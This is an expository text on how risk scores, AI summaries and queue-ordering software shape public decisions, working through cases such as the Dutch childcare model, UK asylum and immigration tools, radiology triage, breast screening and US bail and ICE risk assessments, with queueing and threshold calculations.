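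Amnesty International described the Dutch childcare model as a discriminatory loop that reinforced itself. Such a loop was possible because the benefits service kept retraining the model on applications that the model had selected, though the service also added some randomly chosen applications. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, nationality lost influence as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. Adding correct cases to the training data can evidently weaken such a loop. The ministry did not say how many of the examples were random, so the strength of this loop is unknown.

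### Facts that a summary leaves out

A reviewer can have the right case in front of her and still miss the fact that would change its outcome. This could happen with Asylum Case Summarisation, a tool tested by the British government that uses a language model to condense asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week trials in 2024. In the first, 60 decision-makers used the tool, and in the second, 45 did, with a comparison group of 15 in each trial. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

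People with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72. Technical specialists had read every summary before the decision-makers received it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluators checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups.

This last result provides little evidence about the danger of omissions, because the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be faulty. The trial tested how people decide with summaries that have passed an expert check, not whether they would notice that an unchecked summary had left out, say, an applicant's account of an arrest. In interviews, users said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of how something they never saw affected them.

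The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left these references out to keep the pilot simple, and some users said that this reduced the time they saved. Of the 26 survey respondents, only 11 (42%) thought the summary gave them the right amount of information, and 6 (23%) were not fully confident in it.

A second tool in the same evaluation, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises official notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. It supplies references, and decision-makers have to open the full note before relying on it. In principle, that makes the tool closer to highlighting than to filtering. But according to EIN, an immigration law information service, lawyers who wrote an opinion on both tools argue that they filter the source by writing new text for the decision-maker instead of indexing or organising what already exists.

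Who is right depends on what decision-makers do after reading the summary. In *Asylum*, Norris (2026), the minister responsible, told parliament that the summarisation tool became operational on 27 April 2026 and that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they do, the summary only highlights parts of the evidence. The 23 minutes saved could come from navigating the transcript faster, as several users said, or from skipping parts of it, and the average time can't show which.

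The published evidence on accuracy also predates the launch by more than a year. A week before the launch, Norris answered a question about error rates with figures from the 2024 pilot. In his later answer, he mentioned regular quality checks on interviews and decisions but didn't say whether specialists would keep reading every summary. Applicants know what they said and might spot an omission, but SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* notes that nobody tells them when staff have used the tools in their cases.

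### Checking what was withheld

The simplest check is to count how many cases arrived at each gate, how many a person opened and how many left unopened, and to break the figures down by route and by group. The count should include cases removed by secondary rules, like the Dutch exclusion of applications that would disrupt other work. It can't include people who never applied. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare but had not claimed it.

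A count shows how many files nobody opened, but finding out what they contain takes a random sample. If the benefits office samples 500 of its 99,000 unflagged files and finds 10 errors, it can estimate an error rate of 2%, or 1,980 errors in all. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 950 to 3,600. A sample of 2,000 files with 40 errors would narrow that range to roughly 1,400 to 2,700. Even if a sample of 300 files contained no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1%.

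The office can check a random sample within its existing capacity. If it uses 100 of its 1,000 monthly checks on randomly chosen files, it misses about 30 errors it would have found in flagged files and finds about 2 in the random ones. The loss is probably smaller in practice, because the office would drop the flagged files with the lowest scores. The random files also provide training data that the model did not select. Since a check can harm the person checked, reviewers should work from documents the office already holds, and the office should continue payments during the check. Amsterdam's first test included re-investigations without consequences, which shows that a public body can arrange such checks.

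Checking a summary requires the full transcript. Two people read it and list the facts that could affect the decision before they see the software's summary. They then mark each fact as present, altered or missing in the summary, and mark any statement that the transcript doesn't support. To look for bias, they can change one detail in a transcript, such as the applicant's sex, and compare what the software's summaries of the two versions leave out. They should repeat this many times, because a language model can produce different summaries of the same text.

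All these checks depend on records that the office has to keep from the start. For case selection, it needs to log each score, the model version, that day's cut-off and the cases below it. For summaries, it needs to log the text the reviewer saw, the passages behind each statement and whether she opened the original. The log should also name everyone who receives the scores. In December 2021 the Dutch government told parliament that the benefits service had not used the childcare model in certain of its fraud investigations. Four months later, after questions from journalists, the Ministry of Finance had to correct that statement.

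## Testing whether the order of a queue decides the outcome

Sorting a list leaves every case on it, so Parasuraman and colleagues counted a priority list as automation of information acquisition. In the imaginary benefits office, that classification is right if caseworkers clear the whole list every day and payments continue in the meantime. A claimant at the bottom of the list then gets her answer at four o'clock instead of ten, but loses nothing by waiting.

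The same list can decide outcomes if the office runs out of time or places before it reaches the bottom, or if waiting does harm. An investigator can test this by imagining the list in reverse order. If everyone would still get the same outcome, the sorting is only acquisition. If anyone's outcome would change, it is also decision selection, and the stage map needs a second entry for it, like the one for a form check that ends an application. That entry's level is 8 if staff can look up the cases they never reached, and 10 if they can't.

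### Places that run out

Supportive homes combine subsidised housing with help from support workers. Many homelessness services in the United States have far fewer of these homes than people who need them. Staff interview each person with a questionnaire, such as the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, and turn the answers into a vulnerability score. On its own, the score belongs to the analysis stage of the model. Staff then offer homes to the people with the highest scores.

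Suppose a service ranks 1,000 referrals for 150 homes. The person ranked 150th gets a home and the person ranked 151st does not, so the 150th score is the threshold, although it isn't written in any policy. If a budget cut reduces the number of homes to 100, the threshold rises to the 100th score and 50 people lose the homes they would have had, though nobody has reassessed their need. Whoever cut the budget may have seen only the number of places. When an office sets a threshold by weighing the consequences of errors, somebody can be asked to defend it.

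Scores with few possible values leave many people tied. Suppose there are 150 homes, 120 people score 15 or more, and another 60 score exactly 14. The last 30 homes go to half of those 60, and the tie-break rule determines which half. If the service breaks ties by interview date, that date decides who in this group gets a home.

A person's rank also depends on who else joins the list. Suppose a woman is 60th and the service fills 20 homes a month. She might expect a home within three months. But if 25 people with higher scores join every month, she moves back five places a month and never gets one, even though her own score has not changed.

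There is a good case for ranking by need, because order of arrival rewards people who knew where to apply and got there early. With 150 homes for 1,000 people, every rule leaves 850 without one. The case for the score depends on whether it identifies the people who would gain most from a home, who are not necessarily the most vulnerable. It also depends on how fully people answer the questions, since someone who does not want to tell a stranger about a mental illness or a violent partner may get a lower score than her situation warrants.

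### How a flag moves waiting time

Even when an office eventually answers everyone, a late answer may be of little use. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can show how much waiting time a priority flag shifts from one group to another.

Take one reviewer who sees flagged cases first, but finishes the case in hand before starting another (a non-preemptive queue). Cases arrive at random. Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are quick and a few take long, and flagged cases take as long on average as the rest. Let λ be the number of cases that arrive per hour and μ the number the reviewer can complete per hour. Then ρ = λ/μ is the share of her time that she is busy, and ρ₁ is the share she spends on flagged cases. The average waits before review are:

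- **Flagged cases:** W₀ / (1 − ρ₁)
- **Unflagged cases:** W₀ / [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)]
- **All cases, in order of arrival:** W₀ / (1 − ρ)

W₀ = ρ/μ is the average time a new arrival waits for the reviewer to finish the case in hand, counted as zero when she is free. Dividing by (1 − ρ₁) adds the time for flagged cases that go first. The second factor is there because unflagged cases also wait behind one another.

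If the reviewer can complete 10 cases an hour, 9 arrive each hour and 10% of those are flagged, then ρ is 0.9, ρ₁ is 0.09 and W₀ is 0.09 hours, or 5.4 minutes. Flagged cases wait an average of 5.4/0.91, or about 6 minutes, and the rest wait an average of 5.4/(0.91 × 0.1), or about 59 minutes. If the reviewer took cases in order of arrival, the average wait would be 54 minutes for both groups.

The average over all cases is still 54 minutes because flagging adds no capacity. It takes about 48 minutes off each flagged case and adds about 5 minutes to each unflagged case, and there are nine unflagged cases for every flagged one.

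A serious case that the tool misses waits with the unflagged cases, for about 59 minutes. That is only 5 minutes longer than without the tool, but ten times as long as if the tool had flagged it. If the tool flags 95% of serious cases, their average wait falls from 54 minutes to less than 9. A supplier could truthfully advertise that average, which combines 95 patients who wait about 6 minutes with 5 who wait about an hour. The average wait for serious cases falls whenever the tool flags a larger share of them than of all cases. In this example, it would only have to flag just over 10% of serious cases.

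The effect depends heavily on how busy the reviewer is and how much the tool flags.

| Arrivals per hour | Share flagged | Flagged wait | Unflagged wait | Wait in order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 3 min | 6 min | 6 min |
| 8 | 10% | 5 min | 26 min | 24 min |
| 9 | 10% | 6 min | 59 min | 54 min |
| 9 | 40% | 8 min | 84 min | 54 min |
| 9.5 | 10% | 6 min | 126 min | 114 min |

At 5 arrivals an hour, the order of the queue hardly matters. At 9, raising the flagged share from 10% to 40% makes a missed case wait 25 minutes longer. A supplier who lowers the tool's threshold to catch more of the serious cases therefore also makes each remaining miss more dangerous. At 11, the unflagged backlog keeps growing by one case an hour, but flagged cases still wait only about 7 minutes, so staff looking only at flagged cases would not notice the backlog.

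### Radiology triage software

Some hospitals use software that checks each scan for one urgent condition, such as a blocked artery in the brain, and moves suspected cases up the radiologist's list. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such product in 2018, for possible strokes. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), FDA researchers Thompson, Levine and colleagues used queueing theory and simulation, rather than hospital records, to calculate how much time such software would save.

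The paper's main example has one radiologist who takes 10 minutes per image. One image in ten shows the disease, and the software flags 95% of those and wrongly flags 11% of the others. Unlike the reviewer above, the radiologist interrupts the current image as soon as a flagged one arrives. When she is busy 30% of the time, the software saves a patient with the disease only a few minutes of waiting. When she is busy 80% of the time, the saving is about an hour according to the paper's text, but roughly 36 minutes in its summary plot for almost the same software. The smaller figure must be right, because the average wait without the software would be only 40 minutes.

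On the same assumptions, a flagged image waits about 2 minutes and a diseased image that the software misses waits about 49. Adding a second radiologist reduces the time saved, since the queue is already shorter. The saving disappears if the software flags nothing or everything.

Such delays can change how well a stroke patient recovers. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of several trials in which 3.9% of patients ended up less disabled for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment began. By the upside-down test, the worklist therefore performs decision selection, although it never proposes a treatment. The calculation also leaves out patients with other emergencies, who wait with the unflagged patients if the software looks only for strokes. The FDA researchers said they would need a new measure for lists that contain several urgent diseases.

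Hospital results vary as widely as the formula suggests. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, describes a deployment in which the median time to detect a brain haemorrhage fell from 512 minutes to 19. In another, doctors notified the stroke team 22 minutes sooner and began the procedure to reach the blocked artery 23 minutes sooner. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* cites an emergency setting where the average time to a haemorrhage report fell only from 75 minutes to 69, but also cites a fall from several days to 91 minutes for scans of cancer patients with unsuspected blood clots in the lung. Software could save much more time on the cancer scans because they had been waiting much longer.

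The 91-minute figure covers only clots that the software correctly flagged, so a hospital that quoted it alone would leave out the patients whose clots the software missed.

Reordering a queue may help cases in a middle priority band only a little. *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* reports a test by Nam and colleagues in which prioritising chest X-rays cut the time to report critical cases from 56 minutes to 11, but cut the time for urgent cases, the next band down, only from 35 minutes to 31.

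Some studies change more than the order of the queue. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* compared eight radiologists reading chest X-rays in order of arrival with the same radiologists using a sorted list and software that drafted reports. Sorting a fixed list can't reduce its average waiting time unless the cases that are quicker to read go first, so any large fall in the overall average would have to come mainly from faster reading. A study like this needs separate figures for urgent cases to show the effect of sorting.

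### One reader or two in breast screening

A score can determine how much scrutiny a case receives, as well as when. In traditional breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, according to Lund University. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Using a score threshold to assign one reader or two is decision selection, because it determines how the clinic will examine the mammogram. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

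The latest results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a screening that did not detect them and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) reports a test of whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse than two readers by more than a set margin. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cancers. The result met the test of non-inferiority, but a difference of 11 cancers is weak evidence that the software prevented any.

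Screening with the software also found a larger share of cancers than the 73.8% found in the comparison group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier analyses, which found that radiologists had 44% less reading and that screening detected 29% more cancers.

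This is much stronger evidence than most offices have about the cases they give less attention. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, so the researchers could count misses in both groups, whereas an error in an unopened benefits file may never be found. But the overall results can't separate the effect of sending some mammograms to a single reader from the effect of the marks, so a clinic that adopted the scores without the marks could not assume the same results.

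### Priority for immigration enforcement

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to find people for enforcement action. The International Bar Association's *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system* puts its caseload at roughly 41,000 people facing possible removal from the country. The association calls the tool AI-powered, but the Home Office says it is not trained and uses rules to include or exclude cases based on set conditions.

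The Home Office gave that description to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British information regulator, in a dispute over a freedom of information request. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a rule recommends a next immigration action, managers can narrow the pool of cases, and the results appear in order of priority. Staff accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either. If they accept, they must enter the action in another system before it happens. The Home Office maintained that IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should take up, and the ICO accepted this.

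On that account, IPIC automates only acquisition. But the Home Office's *IPIC Business Rules Support Service Order Form*, a contract with a supplier, describes a service that lets the department "recommend and prioritise interventions". Recommending an intervention is proposing an action, so IPIC also performs decision selection, at level 4 because staff can reject the recommendation. This is consistent with the department's statement that IPIC never recommends whether to grant an application or bail, because enforcement involves many other actions.

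The Home Office's argument for secrecy suggests that the order of its list can also determine the outcome. The department told the regulator that people who knew the criteria could arrange for their cases to be "extremely low priority" and so evade enforcement. That could happen only if staff take a very long time to reach some low-priority cases, or never reach them. Unlike a patient with an undetected stroke, the person at the bottom of this list benefits from staying there.

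Privacy International (2025), a campaign group, analysed the tool's training materials in a complaint to the regulator. Under the rules for preparing removals, a "get next" function automatically sets the order of recommendations. If caseworkers take whatever comes next, they have no reason to look further down the list, so sorting works almost like filtering. Caseworkers must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. According to the training materials, these reasons help to find faults in the rules and data. That is sensible, but the Home Office gets no such information when staff wrongly accept a recommendation.

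### Checks and their costs in delay

An office should first measure waiting time by score band, from a case's arrival until a person opens it. The average alone is not enough, because even in the example with 9 arrivals an hour and no flags, about 12% of cases wait more than two hours. The figures must also include cases still waiting. If staff answer 80 of 100 claims in two days on average and the other 20 have been waiting for 60 days, the average wait is two days for completed claims but already nearly 14 days for all claims. Where staff eventually read every case, as radiologists do, they can also compare the waits of serious cases that the tool flagged with the waits of serious cases that it missed. This takes some staff time but does not delay anyone's case.

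The next figure is the share of cases in each band that nobody reached within a fixed period, such as 90 days. The office should record why each case left the list, so that it doesn't count people who gave up waiting as served. It can also rerun the ranking with slightly less capacity. If the housing service has 135 places instead of 150, the 15 people who drop out are those who get a home only because of the last tenth of the budget. This test doesn't delay any urgent case either.

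An ageing rule raises a case's priority the longer it waits. It could stop the woman who was 60th on the housing list from moving down it indefinitely, but newcomers with higher scores would miss out on the homes that went to people who had waited longer. In the example of 9 arrivals an hour with 10% flagged, the overall average wait stays at 54 minutes, so taking one minute off the average unflagged wait adds nine minutes to the average flagged wait, raising it from about 6 minutes to 15. That may be acceptable for benefit claims but not for strokes. A ranked list with many bands gives the office more choice, because old cases can overtake those in the middle bands without delaying the most urgent.

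Reserved random slots can delay urgent cases much less. If the office randomly moves one in twenty unflagged cases into the flagged queue, the average wait for flagged cases rises by only about 17 seconds, and the remaining unflagged cases wait about 62 minutes instead of 59. A reviewer then promptly sees about ten randomly chosen unflagged cases every 24 hours, some of which may be serious cases that the tool missed. These slots matter most in an office that never finishes its list.

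Allocating slots at random does more harm when each slot is a home. If the housing service reserved 15 of its 150 homes for a lottery among everyone below the top 135, the people ranked 136th to 150th would almost certainly lose theirs, and each person in the lottery would have less than a 2% chance of getting one. The service could instead limit the lottery to the people ranked 136th to 165th, giving each an even chance. Their scores probably differ too little to justify a firm line between them, so this lottery is less likely to house someone ahead of a person with much more urgent needs. But it can't show whether somebody ranked 800th was scored wrongly.

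## Telling a score from a category and a category from a recommendation

The caseworker in the imaginary benefits office could see the risk model's result as a number, a label or a suggested action. According to Parasuraman and colleagues' 2000 paper, only decision selection requires weighing the consequences of errors, and this criterion helps to assign each form to a stage. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) builds the same division into a mathematical model, in which analysis assigns a probability to each possible state of the world.

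A score of 0.35 means that a housing benefit claim has a 35% probability of containing an error and a 65% probability of being error-free. The office needs more than these probabilities to decide whether to suspend payment.

### How the costs of errors set a threshold

Let p be the probability that the claim contains an error. Suspending a correct claim has a cost, C_FP (for "false positive"), and so does paying a claim that contains an error, C_FN (for "false negative"). If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

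- **Suspend:** (1 − p) × C_FP
- **Continue payment:** p × C_FN

Suspending is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a missed error is four times as bad as a needless suspension, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and a score of 0.35 leads to suspension. If a needless suspension is four times as bad as a missed error, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the same claimant, with the same data, model and score, continues to be paid.

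The formula depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other, so the office doesn't have to value either error separately. That ratio can also be worked out from the threshold. Using a threshold of 0.1 means treating a missed error as nine times as bad as a needless suspension, whatever the staff believe. This inference works only if the scores are true probabilities and the threshold wasn't set by the number of places or staff, as it was on the housing list. If Smart Check's scores had been true probabilities, Amsterdam's cut-off of 0.56 would have meant treating a needless investigation as slightly worse than a missed case. Because the scores were inflated, the real probability at the cut-off was lower, so the city was giving missed cases more weight than that.

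The formula also assumes that acting on a real problem solves it. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) criticise risk scores in medicine and criminal justice for ignoring whether the action would help. A typical score for an arrested person estimates the chance of rearrest after release, but not how much bail would change that chance. If two defendants both score 0.35, the threshold formula treats them alike, even if bail would cut the first one's chance of rearrest to 0.05 and leave the second one's unchanged.

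Imai and colleagues distinguish four groups of people: those who would avoid rearrest whether or not the judge imposed bail, those who would avoid it only if the judge imposed bail, those who would be rearrested either way, and those who would be rearrested only if the judge imposed bail. Their proposed "triage score" estimates how likely a person is to belong to each group. They have not yet built one for any court. Nobody can directly observe which group a person belongs to, because the judge either imposes bail or doesn't, and only the outcome of that decision can be seen.

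### One claim in four forms

Suppose the claim with a score of 0.35 ranks above 96% of the office's claims. The software could show the caseworker any of the following:

| Form | On the screen | Value judgement | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.35 | Which errors count | The model's developers |
| Decile | 10 out of 10 | Whom to compare the claimant with | The supplier or the office |
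| Label | "Medium" or "high" | How many bands to use and where to divide them | The supplier or a manager |
| Named action | "Suspend payment" | How bad each kind of mistake is | Whoever wrote the rule that links scores to actions |

The probability is most useful to a caseworker who has her own view of how serious each kind of mistake would be, because she can compare it with a threshold. But it still depends on what the developers chose to predict. If they counted every error in their training data, a wrong postcode and a concealed job would raise the score equally.

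A decile gives a claim's rank, from the lowest tenth to the highest, but not its probability of error. In this office the top decile contains a claim with a 35% chance of error, but in an office with very few errors it might contain only claims with a chance below 4%. The caseworker can't apply a threshold of 0.2 to a decile unless somebody tells her how often claims in that decile contain errors.

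Category labels carry less information than scores. If the office labels every probability from 0.1 to 0.5 "medium", claims at 0.11 and 0.49 get the same label, even though a threshold of 0.2 falls between them. If it labels the top three deciles "high" instead, the claim at 0.35 becomes "high" with the same probability as before.

Under the 2000 paper's criterion, the probability and the decile belong to analysis, and the named action belongs to decision selection. The label is harder to place because, although it only describes the claim, somebody had to choose where "medium" ends, usually so that staff will treat cases on either side of the line differently.

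### COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the arrested person and on what conditions. One such condition is cash bail, which requires the person to deposit money before leaving jail. Many courts give judges a risk assessment, and two well-known assessments present their results differently.

COMPAS, a commercial tool, scores defendants in deciles. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes it as a black-box model with hundreds of inputs. A judge who sees a score of 8 learns that the defendant ranks above about 70% of a comparison group. To compare this with a threshold, the judge would also need to know the rearrest rate at that score and whether the comparison group resembles the people who come before that court.

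The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses eight facts about criminal history plus the person's age. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. The scoring is the same everywhere. As Imai and colleagues explain, each jurisdiction has its own Decision Making Framework, which uses local circumstances and values to turn the scores into a recommendation on release, bail and monitoring.

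This arrangement closely follows the boundary between analysis and decision selection. Two people in different counties with the same history can get the same scores but different recommendations, and a defence lawyer can trace the difference to the local framework. A county that becomes more tolerant of missed court dates can rewrite its framework without changing anyone's score.

Some value judgements remain in the scores. In Imai and colleagues' data from Utah, "new criminal activity" means an arrest or citation for any offence that can lead to incarceration. An arrest for a minor offence therefore counts as much as one for a serious offence, and an arrest counts even if the person turns out to be innocent.

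### Isolating the recommendation in Kentucky

Courts usually introduce scores and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changes judges' decisions. Kentucky was an exception. From March 2011 to June 2013, court staff used the same checklist to give each defendant 0 to 24 points for the risk of rearrest or missing court. They told the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), but not the number of points. From June 2011, a state law recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

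Albright analysed about 131,000 initial bail decisions from this period. Before the law, judges set no money bail in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, and high-risk cases showed no similar rise. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, so part of the 15-point rise may be due to the risk levels themselves.

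To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just below 14 points with those just above. After the law, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and previous felony convictions were more common above the line. Subtracting this earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Allowing for judges who had not used the risk levels earlier gives a range of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. This is an increase of 30–40%, since 16% of defendants with 14 points avoided money bail.

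A second test looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could already see that these people were low-risk, so the label gave them almost no new information. The share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a mistake for the judge. If a released person commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state had recommended release. Suppose a judge considers the blame for a wrongful release four times as bad as imposing bail needlessly. She will impose bail when the chance of rearrest exceeds 20%. If the recommendation halves that blame, the ratio falls to two to one and her threshold rises to 33%. She would now release a defendant with a 25% chance of rearrest, though she has learned nothing new about him. The Kentucky results fit this account but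 can't prove it, because judges may also have changed their decisions out of respect for the legislature.

The recommendation also reflected a choice about how many people should avoid money bail. About 90% of cases were low-risk or moderate-risk, but judges had previously set no money bail in only 32% of all cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation using the same checklist but designed to match existing practice would have applied to scores below 4 points, not below 14.

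Judges still imposed money bail or detention in about half of the cases where the state recommended otherwise. An earlier brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. Both findings can be right, because Albright measured the first bail decision, and a recommendation may change that decision without changing how many people are in jail.

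### Randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the bail hearings at which the judge received the PSA. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases, about half of them with the PSA. They calculated the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the PSA and 75.5% with it, a difference of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0.

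It was harder to measure whether the decisions improved, because when a judge imposes cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released without it. But chance determined which cases came with a PSA, so the researchers could still estimate the difference in error rates between cases with and without one. They found no significant improvement. Following the recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

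An error rate counts a needless bail order and a wrongful release equally, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. In a county that considers needless bail the more serious mistake, the automatic recommendations would look even worse.

The Dane County judge received the scores and the recommendation together, so the trial can't show which of them caused the additional agreement. The trial complements the Kentucky study, which isolates the recommendation's effect but relies on a change in the law instead of random assignment.

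Imai and colleagues report a similar trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. The judges there decided from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. When the PSA system recommended release without cash bail, judges granted it in about 20% of cases without the PSA and 28% with it, according to the shares in the paper. Utah judges were generally harsher than the recommendations, whereas the Dane County judge was generally more lenient. Since both places used the same scoring, the difference must come from the local frameworks, the judges or the people arrested.

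### The Risk Classification Assessment

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide between November 2012 and January 2013 to help decide whether to detain people while it sought to deport them. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the tool's rules from more than 1,700 pages of records they obtained after a lawsuit.

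The tool rated each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high. Rules then turned the two ratings into one of four recommendations: release, detain with the option of bond (a payment for release), detain without bond, or leave the choice to a supervisor. An ICE officer recorded whether they agreed with the recommendation, and a supervisor made the final decision.

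Over time, ICE changed the analysis by altering the points for some offences and the boundaries between risk levels, so people with the same history moved from low to medium risk. It also changed what followed from the ratings. At first, the tool referred a person with two medium ratings to a supervisor without a recommendation, but later it recommended detaining that person without bond. This second change affected only decision selection, because the facts about the person and the ratings stayed the same.

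According to Evans and Koulish, ICE modified the tool partly so that supervisors would override it less often. Agreement between people and software can therefore rise because the software was changed to match existing practice more closely. The researchers asked for the data behind the choice of risk factors and the changes to them, but the documents they received explained neither.

The tool later lost more options. The Intercept (2020) reports that the bond option disappeared in 2015, citing records obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union. In 2017, ICE removed the recommendation to release. The Department of Homeland Security told reporters that ICE did this to match a presidential order on immigration enforcement, according to Defense One (2018). That article describes a tool that always returned "detain", but Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention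 Decisions*, found that the tool could still refer a case to a supervisor.

After the change, releases fell from about 10% of all decisions to about 5%. Officers could still order release, but Hausman found that supervisors became more likely to overrule those orders. The missing recommendation may not explain the whole fall. Albright points out that ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time.

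The tool was at level 4 on the 1978 scale both before and after 2017, because it suggested an action that people were free to reject. A stage profile would therefore not show the change, so the map also needs a list of every action the software can recommend, with the date of each revision.

### Bare scores or explicit recommendations

A bare score lets the caseworker weigh the consequences for each claimant. Stopping rent money does more harm to a family without savings than to someone who can manage for a month, so the threshold for stopping the family's payment should be higher. A fixed recommendation ignores this difference unless its rule includes savings. It may also shift some of the responsibility to people who never see the file. But the caseworker can weigh consequences this way only if the score is a probability, because a decile or a label doesn't give her the number she needs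 to apply her own values.

When a system gives only a score, each reviewer may apply a different threshold without stating it. If one caseworker uses 0.2 and her colleague uses 0.8, a claimant with a score of 0.35 loses or keeps her rent money depending on which of them reviews the file. The wide variation among judges in Kentucky and Virginia suggests that recommendations don't remove this problem, though they give everyone the same starting point.

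An explicit recommendation also puts the value judgement in one place, where outsiders can challenge it, but only if the office publishes the rule. If the office hides the rule, the recommendation still influences decisions, without the openness that is supposed to justify it. People can examine a county's PSA framework as a separate step, whereas ICE kept its tool's results from immigration judges, lawyers and the people it detained.

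The benefits office would probably do better to show the recommendation together with the numbers behind it. At a 0.35 probability of error, suspension does less expected harm if missing an error is more than 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9, times as bad as a needless suspension. The screen could show the probability, this break-even ratio and the ratio the office has adopted, such as four. A caseworker who disagreed could then record whether she doubted the evidence or thought the harms were different for this claimant. Managers would learn more from that than from a bare rejection, although they would have to test whether busy staff read the extra numbers.

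### Labels that work as instructions

An output can still work as a recommendation after the named action is removed. In Kentucky, judges got the same recommendation for defendants with 5 and 6 points, but were told "low" for 5 and "moderate" for 6. Albright estimates that the "low" label made defendants near the cutoff 9.9 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. A score's influence on later decisions also matters in law, as in the European Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring.

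An investigator can begin with the office's written rules. A label works as an instruction if the manual attaches an action to it, if the software offers different buttons for different labels, or if staff must justify one choice but not the others. Kentucky judges, for example, had to give a reason when they rejected the recommendation, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Decisions near a boundary can show that caseworkers are treating a label as an unwritten instruction. Suppose the benefits office shows caseworkers only labels, and "high" begins at a score of 0.5. Caseworkers suspend 150 of 500 claims that score just under 0.5 and 350 of 500 that score just over it. The probability of error hardly changes at the boundary, but the suspension rate jumps from 30% to 70%. Before attributing the jump to the label, the investigator should check whether anything else changes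 there. For example, at Kentucky's boundary between moderate and high risk, the share of defendants with a previous felony conviction rose from around 40% to 60%. If the office later moves its boundary to 0.6, a jump caused by the label should move there too.

The office can also test the wording on closed files, where no claimant can lose money. It randomly assigns caseworkers to see the probability, the label or the suggested action, and compares how often each group would suspend payment. If "high" and "suspend payment" lead to nearly the same decisions, the map should show the label as decision selection and name whoever set the cutoff for "high".

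When an office revises its tool, it should run a past month's cases through both the old and new versions. If 1,200 of 10,000 cases get a different recommendation, the revision changed 12% of the recommendations even though the facts of the cases were the same. The office can then apply the old recommendation rules to the new scores, and the new rules to the old scores, to see how much of that change comes from analysis and how much from decision selection.

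## Why an automated analysis can settle a decision that a person signs

Software can influence an outcome even when it outputs only a prediction, with no label or suggested action. The best-documented dispute over this concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. naviHealth reviews care for Medicare Advantage plans. Through these plans, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people.

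### How naviHealth uses the prediction

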